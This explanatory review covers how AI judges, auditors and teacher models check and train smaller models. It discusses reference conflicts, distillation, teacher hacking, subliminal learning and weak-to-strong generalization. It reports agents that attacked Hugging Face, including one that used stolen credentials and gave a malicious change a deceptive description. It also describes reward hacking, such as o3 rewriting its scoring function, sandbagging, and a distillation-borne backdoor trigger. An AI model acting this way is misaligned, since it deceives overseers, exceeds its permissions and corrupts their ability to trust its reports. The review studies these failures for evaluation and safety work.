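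Lin and colleagues say their method may reject right answers, but their evidence is indirect. They show that the method's benefit depends on the judge's accuracy, but they don't count how many right answers a judge rejected because the answer key was wrong.

An answer key written by people avoids this problem. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,200 model answers that people had labelled. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer, and they agreed with people much more when given human-written references. However, writing those references takes the human work that comparing against a stronger model is supposed to save.

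### When a supplied answer conflicts with the judge's own

A judge given a reference answer doesn't always use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the reference was changed from "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell". The judge then graded one answer matching each name. It was supposed to grade against the reference, so it should have accepted "Bing Russell" and rejected "Shere Khan".

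Some replacements were random swaps, which used an answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from elsewhere in the dataset. The others were plausible swaps, for which GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The table shows how often five of the thirteen judges gave the verdict the reference required on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Original reference | After random swap | Original reference | After plausible swap |
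|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

After random swaps, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the reference it was given. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater ability doesn't remove the problem, and larger models in the same family were sometimes worse. But GPT-5, the strongest judge they tested, lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

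Changing the prompt helped only partly. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference, its loss on SciQ after random swaps fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, because GPT-4o used the extra text to argue that the reference was false. With plausible swaps, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss on all four datasets.

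A judge that overrides a reference can be right about the facts, since Bing Russell really isn't Mowgli's enemy. Overriding does harm when the reference is right and the judge's information is wrong or out of date. The study suggests that judges override references less often in such cases, since losses were smaller on questions about fast-changing facts. Lee and colleagues also replaced the original reference with the judge's own answer on questions where the two differed. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference, so the judges apparently followed a reference that contradicted them about as well as one that agreed with them.

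Yeadon and colleagues found the opposite problem, that judges deferred to false reference solutions. For each physics question, they made a false solution by altering the correct one, for example by doubling the main number, flipping a sign or introducing a factor of ten. They measured error as the average difference from the human mark, as a share of the marks available. When the five judges' marks were averaged, the error was 0.127 without a solution, 0.083 with the correct solution and 0.316 with the false one. All five judges did worse with a false solution than with none. On five questions worth several marks, every judge gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks.

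The judges still ranked the answers fairly well. The rank correlation between their average mark and the human marks was 0.85 without a solution and 0.77 with a false one. The false solution therefore distorted the marks more than the order of the answers.

The two studies are compatible because they created different conflicts. A random name is obviously wrong, while a doubled number looks like an ordinary result, and even GPT-4o overrode plausible references much less often than random ones. Many of the physics questions required a calculation, but the judges had to return a mark without writing any working, and they were instructed to mark strictly against the solution. Yeadon and colleagues also used newer models, including GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 had rarely overridden a reference in the other study. No experiment has varied these conditions separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

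When a stronger model supplies the reference solution, its mistakes usually look plausible. The greater danger in checking a smaller model's reasoning is therefore probably that the judge will defer to the reference solution, especially if the judge doesn't work through the problem.

A correct reference can also lead a judge to reject a good answer. With the official solutions, all five judges gave full marks to a worthless answer on 2 physics questions, down from 13. But they all gave zero to a fully correct answer on 12 questions, up from 9. These correct answers often differed from the expected one in rounding or phrasing, such as 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4.

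A reference list may also leave out correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check answers to factual questions that had been labelled using reference answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled wrong were factually correct. They then built a grader that also uses retrieved facts when an answer doesn't match the references. Its average error on right answers was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for the best judge given only the references, but its error on wrong answers was higher, at 0.073 compared with 0.027.

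### Missing premises are harder to spot

Suppose the smaller model writes "the discount is 12, and 80 − 12 = 68, so the customer pays 68". The arithmetic is correct, but the solution leaves out the delivery charge, so the judge has to detect a missing step to find the mistake.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared this kind of error with two others. They started with sound explanations of moral judgements about pictures, then removed an important premise, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Six models and 800 people looked for the errors.

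| Error | Models that read images | People |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 30–68% caught, by model | 39% caught |
| Contradiction | 70–94% caught, by model | 69% caught |
| Invented detail | 50–88% caught, by model | 66% caught |

Asking the judge the same question repeatedly didn't stop it from overlooking missing premises. In a test with five attempts per explanation, it detected contradictions in every attempt and made-up details in 95.6% of attempts, but missing premises in only 28.4%. It missed 58% of the omissions in all five attempts.

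More specific prompts helped the stronger model catch omissions, but the one that focused only on omissions also led to more false alarms. The model caught 31% of the omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the three types of error, with false alarms on 20% of the sound explanations in both cases. When asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound explanations. These were moral arguments, where people can disagree about which premises are necessary, so the rates may be different for mathematics.

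### Do judges favour models like themselves?

Several studies have found self-preference, a judge's tendency to give higher marks to its own answers or those of closely related models. Lee and colleagues describe it as a recurring concern in research on judges. According to OwnYourAI's summary of *No Free Labels*, human-written references reduced self-preference.

A judge that accepts an error it would also make can appear to favour the smaller model, even if it isn't biased towards that model's style. A correct reference should reduce this effect by making the judge more likely to reject the error.

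The bias doesn't appear in every setting. When Yeadon and colleagues had models mark physics essays, the models marked AI-written essays lower than human-written ones in nearly all conditions. Human markers gave the two groups averages of 66.4 and 66.2 out of 100.

Methods such as prediction-powered inference use a sample of human labels to correct an overall accuracy estimate for such biases, but the judge's grades can replace only some of the human labels that would otherwise be needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions in its experiments were even smaller.

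### Using AI to audit AI agents

Some of the most recent evidence on judges comes from reviews of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped investigate. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis.

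METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that this model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary didn't make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. A second AI review suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

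The analysis also contained ordinary errors. One reviewing agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR believes a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But the investigators say they couldn't have examined so much material in the available time without AI. Their report describes what they noticed during one investigation, so it gives no error rate.

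In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured the error rates of five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8, as auditors of agent transcripts that METR had collected earlier and human reviewers had labelled. They tested the models on two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means cheating to get a high score on a task. In one example, OpenAI's o3 rewrote its scoring function so that it would always pass. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by deliberately doing badly. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models that researchers had instructed to sabotage a task, and the instructions were then edited out of the reasoning.

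At a threshold where 5% of harmless transcripts raised a false alarm, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. These results don't show how many reasoning errors the same models would catch, because an honest mistake may leave different evidence from misbehaviour. An agent that rewrites its own scoring function leaves a suspicious action in the transcript, while "15% of 80 is 16" looks like any other calculation.

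### Why most alarms can be false

A 5% false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of transcripts with a fault, $t$ the share of faults the auditor catches and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

The table applies this to 10,000 transcripts, with $t$ = 80% and $f$ = 5%.

| Transcripts with a fault | Faults caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
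|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

If 1% of the transcripts contain a fault, about six out of seven alarms are false. Even an auditor that caught every fault would produce five false alarms for each real one at the same false-positive rate. An auditor that caught 80% of the faults would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8% for half of its alarms to be real.

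False alarms also accumulate when a judge checks every step. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it would flag no steps in 36% ($0.95^{20}$) of correct 20-step solutions and at least one step in the other 64%.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. An estimate has to allow for the auditor's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds a judge's error rates into its estimate of a model's accuracy, and a simple version of this idea works here. If the auditor flags a share $q$ of the transcripts, then

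$$q = \pi t + (1-\pi)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

If 1% of transcripts contain faults, the auditor flags 5.75% of all transcripts, and the formula gives (0.0575 − 0.05)/0.75 = 1%. But when faults are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. If the true false-positive rate were 6% and the investigators still assumed 5%, the auditor would flag 6.74% and the estimate would be 2.3%, more than twice the correct figure.

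### How well do judges agree with people?

Model judges often agree well with people when there is a clear standard. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, people checked 300 answers against a reference, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in 92.67% of cases. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared model judges with people on 20 datasets and found the models reliable on some tasks, including evaluating mathematical reasoning. But agreement varied widely between tasks, and step-by-step reasoning didn't consistently improve it.

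*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports a correlation of 0.82 between judge and human ratings. But the people were rating how appropriate the judge's verdicts were, so those verdicts may have influenced their ratings. Four judge models also correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. That agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, since all four came from OpenAI or Google and could have made some of the same mistakes.

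A judge's agreement with people is informative only if the people agree with one another. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. A judge that disagreed substantially with ratings this consistent would probably be wrong.

The human markers in Yeadon and colleagues' study of physics essays, by contrast, hardly agreed on which essays were better, with an average rank correlation of only 0.054 between two markers. When the models were also given human-marked essays as examples, their average mark came within 3.2 points of the average human mark, compared with 13.4 points without any guidance. Two human markers typically differed by 6.8 points. But the models' ranking of the essays still had almost no correlation with the human ranking. The models had apparently learned what marks people usually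 give, without getting better at telling which essays people preferred.

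## What does a smaller model inherit when a stronger one is its training target?

A smaller model trained to imitate a stronger one can inherit the stronger model's mistakes, and sometimes preferences that never appear in the training text. It often still lacks much of what makes the stronger model good. The training also makes the stronger model a worse check on the smaller model's reasoning, because the smaller model has been trained to agree with it.

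In distillation, the training loss measures the difference between the two models, usually as a KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's distributions. This loss is lowest when the two models make identical predictions, and it doesn't depend on ground truth. If the teacher wrongly assumes that the shop's discount also covers delivery, training pushes a student that gives the correct answer, 73, towards 72.25.

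### Teacher hacking

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied what they call teacher hacking, where training moves the student closer to the teacher but further from the truth. If $p_k$ is the student's distribution after $k$ updates, $p_t$ the teacher's and $\rho$ the true one, teacher hacking means that the distance from $p_k$ to $p_t$ falls while the distance from $p_k$ to $\rho$ rises.

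An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true distribution gives 73 a probability of 0.90, 72.25 a probability of 0.05 and all other answers combined 0.05, while the teacher gives them 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The distances are KL divergences with the student's distribution as the second argument.

| Stage of training | Student's probabilities (73, 72.25, other) | Distance from teacher | Distance from truth |
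|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Middle | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| End | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0 | 0.27 |

At first, imitation removes mistakes that the teacher doesn't make. Later, it adds the teacher's own mistake.

Nobody knows the true distribution for real language, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a third model, called the oracle, to define it. The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters. The teachers and students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters. The experiment had three stages:

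1. The oracle answered a set of prompts, and both the teacher and the student trained on its answers.
2. The student trained to match the teacher's distributions on a larger set of prompts, such as 200,000 news articles to summarise.
3. On new prompts, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle.

In the main test, a student with 250 million parameters trained on the same teacher-written answers for 50 passes. Its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Translation and instruction following gave similar results. When the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every batch, both distances kept falling. For summaries, the lowest distance from the oracle was about 17 with new answers and about 19 with fixed ones.

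Teacher hacking differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student also gets further from the teacher on new prompts. But when the largest teacher trained the smallest student, both distances rose, which looks like overfitting.

Several changes reduced the problem. Training on the fixed answers for only one to three passes kept the distance from the oracle stable. Having the student write 10% of the training answers prevented most of the later rise in that distance, and having it write 50% prevented all of it. More varied prompts helped with summarization and instruction following but made little difference in translation. Using several teacher answers per prompt also helped.

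Developers may be able to detect teacher hacking without an oracle. When training used new answers, the distance from the teacher fell in a straight line against training time on a log-log plot. When training used fixed answers, the distance left that line at about the time the distance from the oracle began to rise.

The teacher was equally imperfect in every version of the experiment, so its faults alone can't explain the rise. Repeated training on the same answers was also necessary. A student that avoids teacher hacking can still inherit the teacher's mistakes, because a perfect copy of the teacher would be exactly as far from the oracle as the teacher is.

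### Which mistakes does the student copy?

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, gave teacher models a specific fault and tested whether student models acquired it. The task was to score eight items in a list, and the faulty teachers stopped after seven in about 20% of their outputs. The students almost never did this at the start. The students then trained by on-policy distillation.

The order of the KL divergence made a large difference. After 42 updates, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, and reverse KL by less than 0.05 points. Suppose the student makes the error with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$. In a simplified model with learning rate $\eta$, the logarithm of the student's odds of making the error changes at these rates:

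$$\text{forward: } 2\eta(q-p), \qquad \text{reverse: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

With $q$ = 0.2 and $p$ = 0.0007, the forward rate is about 0.4η and the reverse rate is about 0.008η. Under reverse KL, the factor $p$ makes learning slow for anything the student rarely does. The formulas predict the direction and endpoint of the change, but not its actual speed.

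Reverse KL delays such errors but doesn't reliably prevent them. Three of eight Qwen3 students acquired the fault over 210 updates. Qwen3 students that already showed the fault in about 0.1% of samples learned it within 42 updates. The inherited fault was also easy to miss, because it appeared only when the students sampled, not when they always wrote their most probable token.

A teacher's wrong predictions may even transfer more than its right ones. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distillation from an imperfect teacher increased student-teacher agreement disproportionately where the teacher was wrong. Its explanation is that a confident, correct teacher adds little to what the student already learns from the training labels, so the teacher has most influence where its predictions contradict the labels. Other training methods often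 reached the same accuracy without this effect.

A student model can inherit harmful behaviour from its teacher while its ordinary safety results improve. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which a student learned to behave harmfully when a prompt contained a trigger, while getting better at refusing harmful prompts without the trigger. The attackers had to control both the teacher and the training prompts.

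### Subliminal learning

Filtering a teacher's mistakes out of its text may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment as follows:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
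2. A program discards any continuation that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter in Cloud and colleagues' original experiment removed 23% to 38% of the number data. The remaining numbers still carried the preference. In Nief and colleagues' wolf test, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, the rate was 50.4% when training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that identifies the model as Qwen. The rate was 97.9% when both used a prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT.

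The signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A filter for references to wolves would find none in such data.

#### Why a shared starting model matters

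Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same parameters, $\theta_0$. Here is an outline for a squared-error loss. Further training changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some input with respect to its parameters, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$. The student then takes one gradient step to match those outputs:

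$$\delta = \eta J^\top J\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step $\delta$ therefore points partly towards the teacher's change whenever that change affects the outputs, and never points away from it. This holds even if the input is a list of numbers. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters, because the difference between the models' outputs is then no longer approximately $J\Delta$.

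This covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may not stay aligned, especially once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) raises the same limit and studies longer training with an image classifier. In this version of the experiment, also described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits but has extra outputs that its training doesn't use. The student learns only to copy those extra outputs on unrelated inputs such as random noise. It acquires some of the teacher's ability without seeing the digits or their labels.

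#### How robust is the effect?

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect to a single steering direction. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's hidden states in one direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift removed over half of the trait. Adding the direction also helped a model predict numbers it had written under the instruction, but a direction from OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. This fits the finding that the trait transfers poorly between models.

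Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of small LoRA adapters, and it usually weakened when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. In the wolf experiment, removing the default system prompt from the test reduced the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%.

However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also tested students that differed from their teachers. The table gives the share of students that named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student, and the median increase among those students.

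| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

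Transfer doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is much weaker without one. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in on-policy distillation, where the teacher writes none of the training text. This matters if developers use a reference model's scores as a training signal. These experiments mostly transferred simple preferences, so they don't show that a specific reasoning error would pass through unrelated text in the same way.

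### How incomplete is the imitation?

Fidelity is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's, and it doesn't always rise with accuracy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to copy teachers of the same design. With more training data, the students matched their teachers more closely but became less accurate. When the teacher was a more accurate group of three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together, but a large gap remained between the student's predictions and the teacher's. A larger student barely narrowed it, and the students didn't fully match their teachers even on the training data.

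Stanton and colleagues also explain why agreement alone can't show that a student has copied its teacher. Suppose three independently trained models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of the questions, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second model looks like a better copy of the third only because it is right more often. To separate copying from accuracy, they also measured how closely a teacher matched a student of another, independent teacher.

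Later results are mixed. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how closely language models agreed with their teachers and how well they performed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong correlation when a model was used to train a copy of itself on little data, though the copy never agreed completely with the original.

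Small language models may lack the capacity or knowledge to use a strong teacher's reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained student models on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5 students.

| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
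|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The two smallest students did better with short reasoning and with the small teacher, while the two largest did better with long reasoning and the large teacher. Training on strong teachers' solutions had its largest effect on the students' use of words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A student can therefore sound more like its teacher without reasoning as well as the teacher does.

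*Cognitive Flow* (Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning style with that of three students trained on its outputs and that of QwQ-32B, which developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning. A language model labelled each reasoning step by type, such as calculation or verification, and the researchers counted how often one type followed another. The table gives each model's KL divergence from DeepSeek-R1's pattern, so lower numbers mean a more similar style.

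| Model | Elementary problems | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B student | 1.615 | 0.065 | 0.423 |
| 32B student | 1.827 | 0.080 | 0.783 |
| 14B student | 1.356 | 0.109 | 0.293 |
| QwQ-32B, not a student | 0.268 | 0.074 | 0.260 |

Matos and colleagues conclude that distillation transfers the teacher's style well on high-school problems. But QwQ-32B, which wasn't distilled from the teacher, was about as close to it, so the similarity may come from the problems. On elementary problems, the students were much further from the teacher than QwQ-32B was, and less of their reasoning was verification. The method doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct, so these differences don't show which model reasons better.

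### What happens to the detection signal?

A student that copies its teacher imperfectly will sometimes disagree with it, and many of those disagreements will come from the student's mistakes. The danger is in the answers they agree on. In the earlier example, the two models had accuracies of 70% and 90% and independent errors. Suppose the larger model then trains the smaller one. The figures after training are invented.

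| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy | 70% | 87% |
| Answers flagged by disagreement | 36% | 4.5% |
| Student's wrong answers that are flagged | 97% | 31% |
| Same wrong answer from both models | 1% | 9% |

The student has improved, but most of its remaining mistakes are ones the teacher also makes. Having people correct every flagged answer would leave 1% of all answers wrong before the training and 9% after it.

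Training can also make repetition loops more common, and the teacher's probabilities don't reveal them. In *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the share of a student's answers with repetition loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during on-policy distillation. In one loop, the student and teacher always had the same first choice, and the median KL divergence between them was 0.0004. When the teacher continued from such loops, it kept repeating the text in 93% of cases.

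A student's agreement with its teacher also depends on whether the question was in the student's training data. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes a method that uses the increase in agreement to help identify the prompts a student trained on. High agreement on a familiar prompt may therefore reflect that training.

This could also affect some tests of error detection. Yu and colleagues list Qwen3 among the model families that use on-policy distillation. In Ma's study, described earlier, Qwen3-32B scored Qwen3-8B's answers, and most tokens were in wrong answers but showed little divergence between the two models. This may be partly because the larger model, or a closely related one, helped train the smaller one, if that is how it was trained.

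### Checking against something other than the teacher

A reference model from another family wasn't the student's training target, so it should share fewer of the faults the student copied. It isn't necessarily a better reference, though, because Gorbett and Jana's results favoured references from the same family, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The other model may also have trained on text from the same teacher. Its sentence structure can hint at this, since *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that students' part-of-speech patterns resemble their teachers'.

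Developers can adapt a control from Stanton and colleagues to help choose a reference model. On questions with known answers, they can count how often the student repeats the teacher's wrong answers and how often it repeats those of an independent model of similar accuracy. If the student repeats the teacher's wrong answers far more often, the independent model is the safer choice for comparing final answers.

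No reference model is needed when a program can check the answer. In *ErrOPD*, a program found the shortened lists by comparing them with the original items. The faulty teacher would have been poor at detecting them because it gave the early ending a probability of about 0.2, a surprisal of only 1.61. A teacher that gave it a probability of 0.001 would have produced a surprisal of 6.91. However, programs can check only what someone has specified. A calculator can confirm that 15% of 80 is 12, but it can't determine whether a shop's discount covers delivery.

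## What does weak-to-strong research show about departing from a supervisor?

In weak-to-strong research, a stronger model trains on the answers of a weaker teacher model, usually called the supervisor. Researchers hope the stronger model will depart from those answers where they are wrong. Disagreement can therefore be a sign of improvement, whereas in a search for reasoning drift it suggests that the reasoning has gotten worse.

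### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started this line of research at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. Their experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This model, the supervisor, then labels new questions.
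2. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could do.

The main measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR, the same kind of share that Gorbett and Jana used for choosing a model. Here it compares the student with the supervisor and the ceiling:

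$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor's accuracy is 70%, the student's 80% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-option language questions | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | a confidence loss |
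| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | training a series of gradually larger models |
| Reward modelling (predicting which chatbot reply people prefer) | about 10%, almost never over 20% | first training the student on the replies without the preferences |

The confidence loss is a term added to the training loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly reduced performance for smaller students.

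Students in these experiments also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On two-option questions, a student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues often found noticeably higher agreement. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes.

Suppose the student in the example answers correctly on half of the questions the supervisor gets wrong, which is 15% of all questions, but gets another 5% wrong that the supervisor had right. The models then disagree on 20% of the questions. A checker that used the supervisor as its reference would flag all of these, but the student would be wrong on only a quarter of them. The checker would also miss the 15% of questions that both models get wrong.

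### Why a student can beat its labels

One explanation is that the student can already do the task, so the labels only have to show which task it is. Burns and colleagues found some support for this. Training on weak labels made the right answers easier to read from the students' hidden states. A linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy before the students trained on weak labels and 78% afterwards.

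The student may also learn a new feature from questions that the supervisor answers correctly using a simpler one. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses small image classifiers and gives the example of a dog that can be recognised by its face or its tail. A supervisor that recognises only faces will correctly label pictures that show both, and the student can learn from those pictures what a tail looks like. The student can then recognise a dog when only the tail is visible, where the supervisor would have to guess. But in the paper's experiments, training the student until it fitted every label removed this advantage and brought its error close to the supervisor's.

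Burns and colleagues saw something similar in language models. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language questions and 5 on reward modelling, but finding the peak required correct labels.

A student can even beat a supervisor that has the same capacity and training method. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for linear regression. A student that sees a limited number of the supervisor's labels can't reproduce the supervisor completely, and what it leaves out may be mostly noise. It needs enough labels to learn from, but not so many that it copies the noise as well. They note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in a large study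 of language-model distillation, also found that too many teacher-labelled examples removed the student's advantage.

### When disagreement measures improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions, the student's improvement is at least as large as its disagreement with the supervisor. Their theorem is about predicting numbers. Let $f(x)$ be the right answer to question $x$, $w(x)$ the supervisor's answer and $s(x)$ the student's, and let the distance between two sets of answers be the average squared difference:

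$$d(a, b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(a(x) - b(x))^2\big]$$

The theorem states that

$$d(s, f) \le d(w, f) - d(s, w).$$

In words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the distance between the two, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is true if training changes only a network's last linear layer.
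- The set contains $f$, so the student could in principle get every answer right.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's answers over all possible questions, not only over a sample.

The proof is short. Imagine moving the student's answers a fraction $t$ of the way towards the right ones. By the first two assumptions, the new function is still one the student could have learned, so by the third it can't be closer to the supervisor than $s$ is:

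$$d\big(s + t(f-s),\, w\big) = d(s,w) + 2t\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)(s-w)\big] + t^2 d(s,f) \ge d(s,w)$$

If we subtract $d(s,w)$, divide by $t$ and let $t$ shrink to zero, we find that the expectation in the middle can't be negative. At $t = 1$, the left-hand side is $d(f,w)$, so $d(f,w)$ is at least $d(s,w) + d(s,f)$. Rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose a shop's customers ask the jacket question in two equally common wordings. The student treats them as the same problem, so it gives both the same number. If the supervisor answers 73 to one wording and 68 to the other, the student learns 70.5, the single number closest to both labels. The table shows this case and two others.

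| Case | Right answers | Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor forgets delivery in one wording | 73, 73 | 73, 68 | 70.5, 70.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Delivery really is free in one wording | 73, 68 | 73, 68 | 70.5, 70.5 | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Supervisor forgets delivery in both | 73, 73 | 68, 68 | 68, 68 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

If the supervisor leaves out delivery only once, the student can't reproduce the inconsistency, so its error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit. The student does copy the mistake in full if the supervisor leaves out delivery both times, and the misfit is then zero.

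### When the assumptions fail

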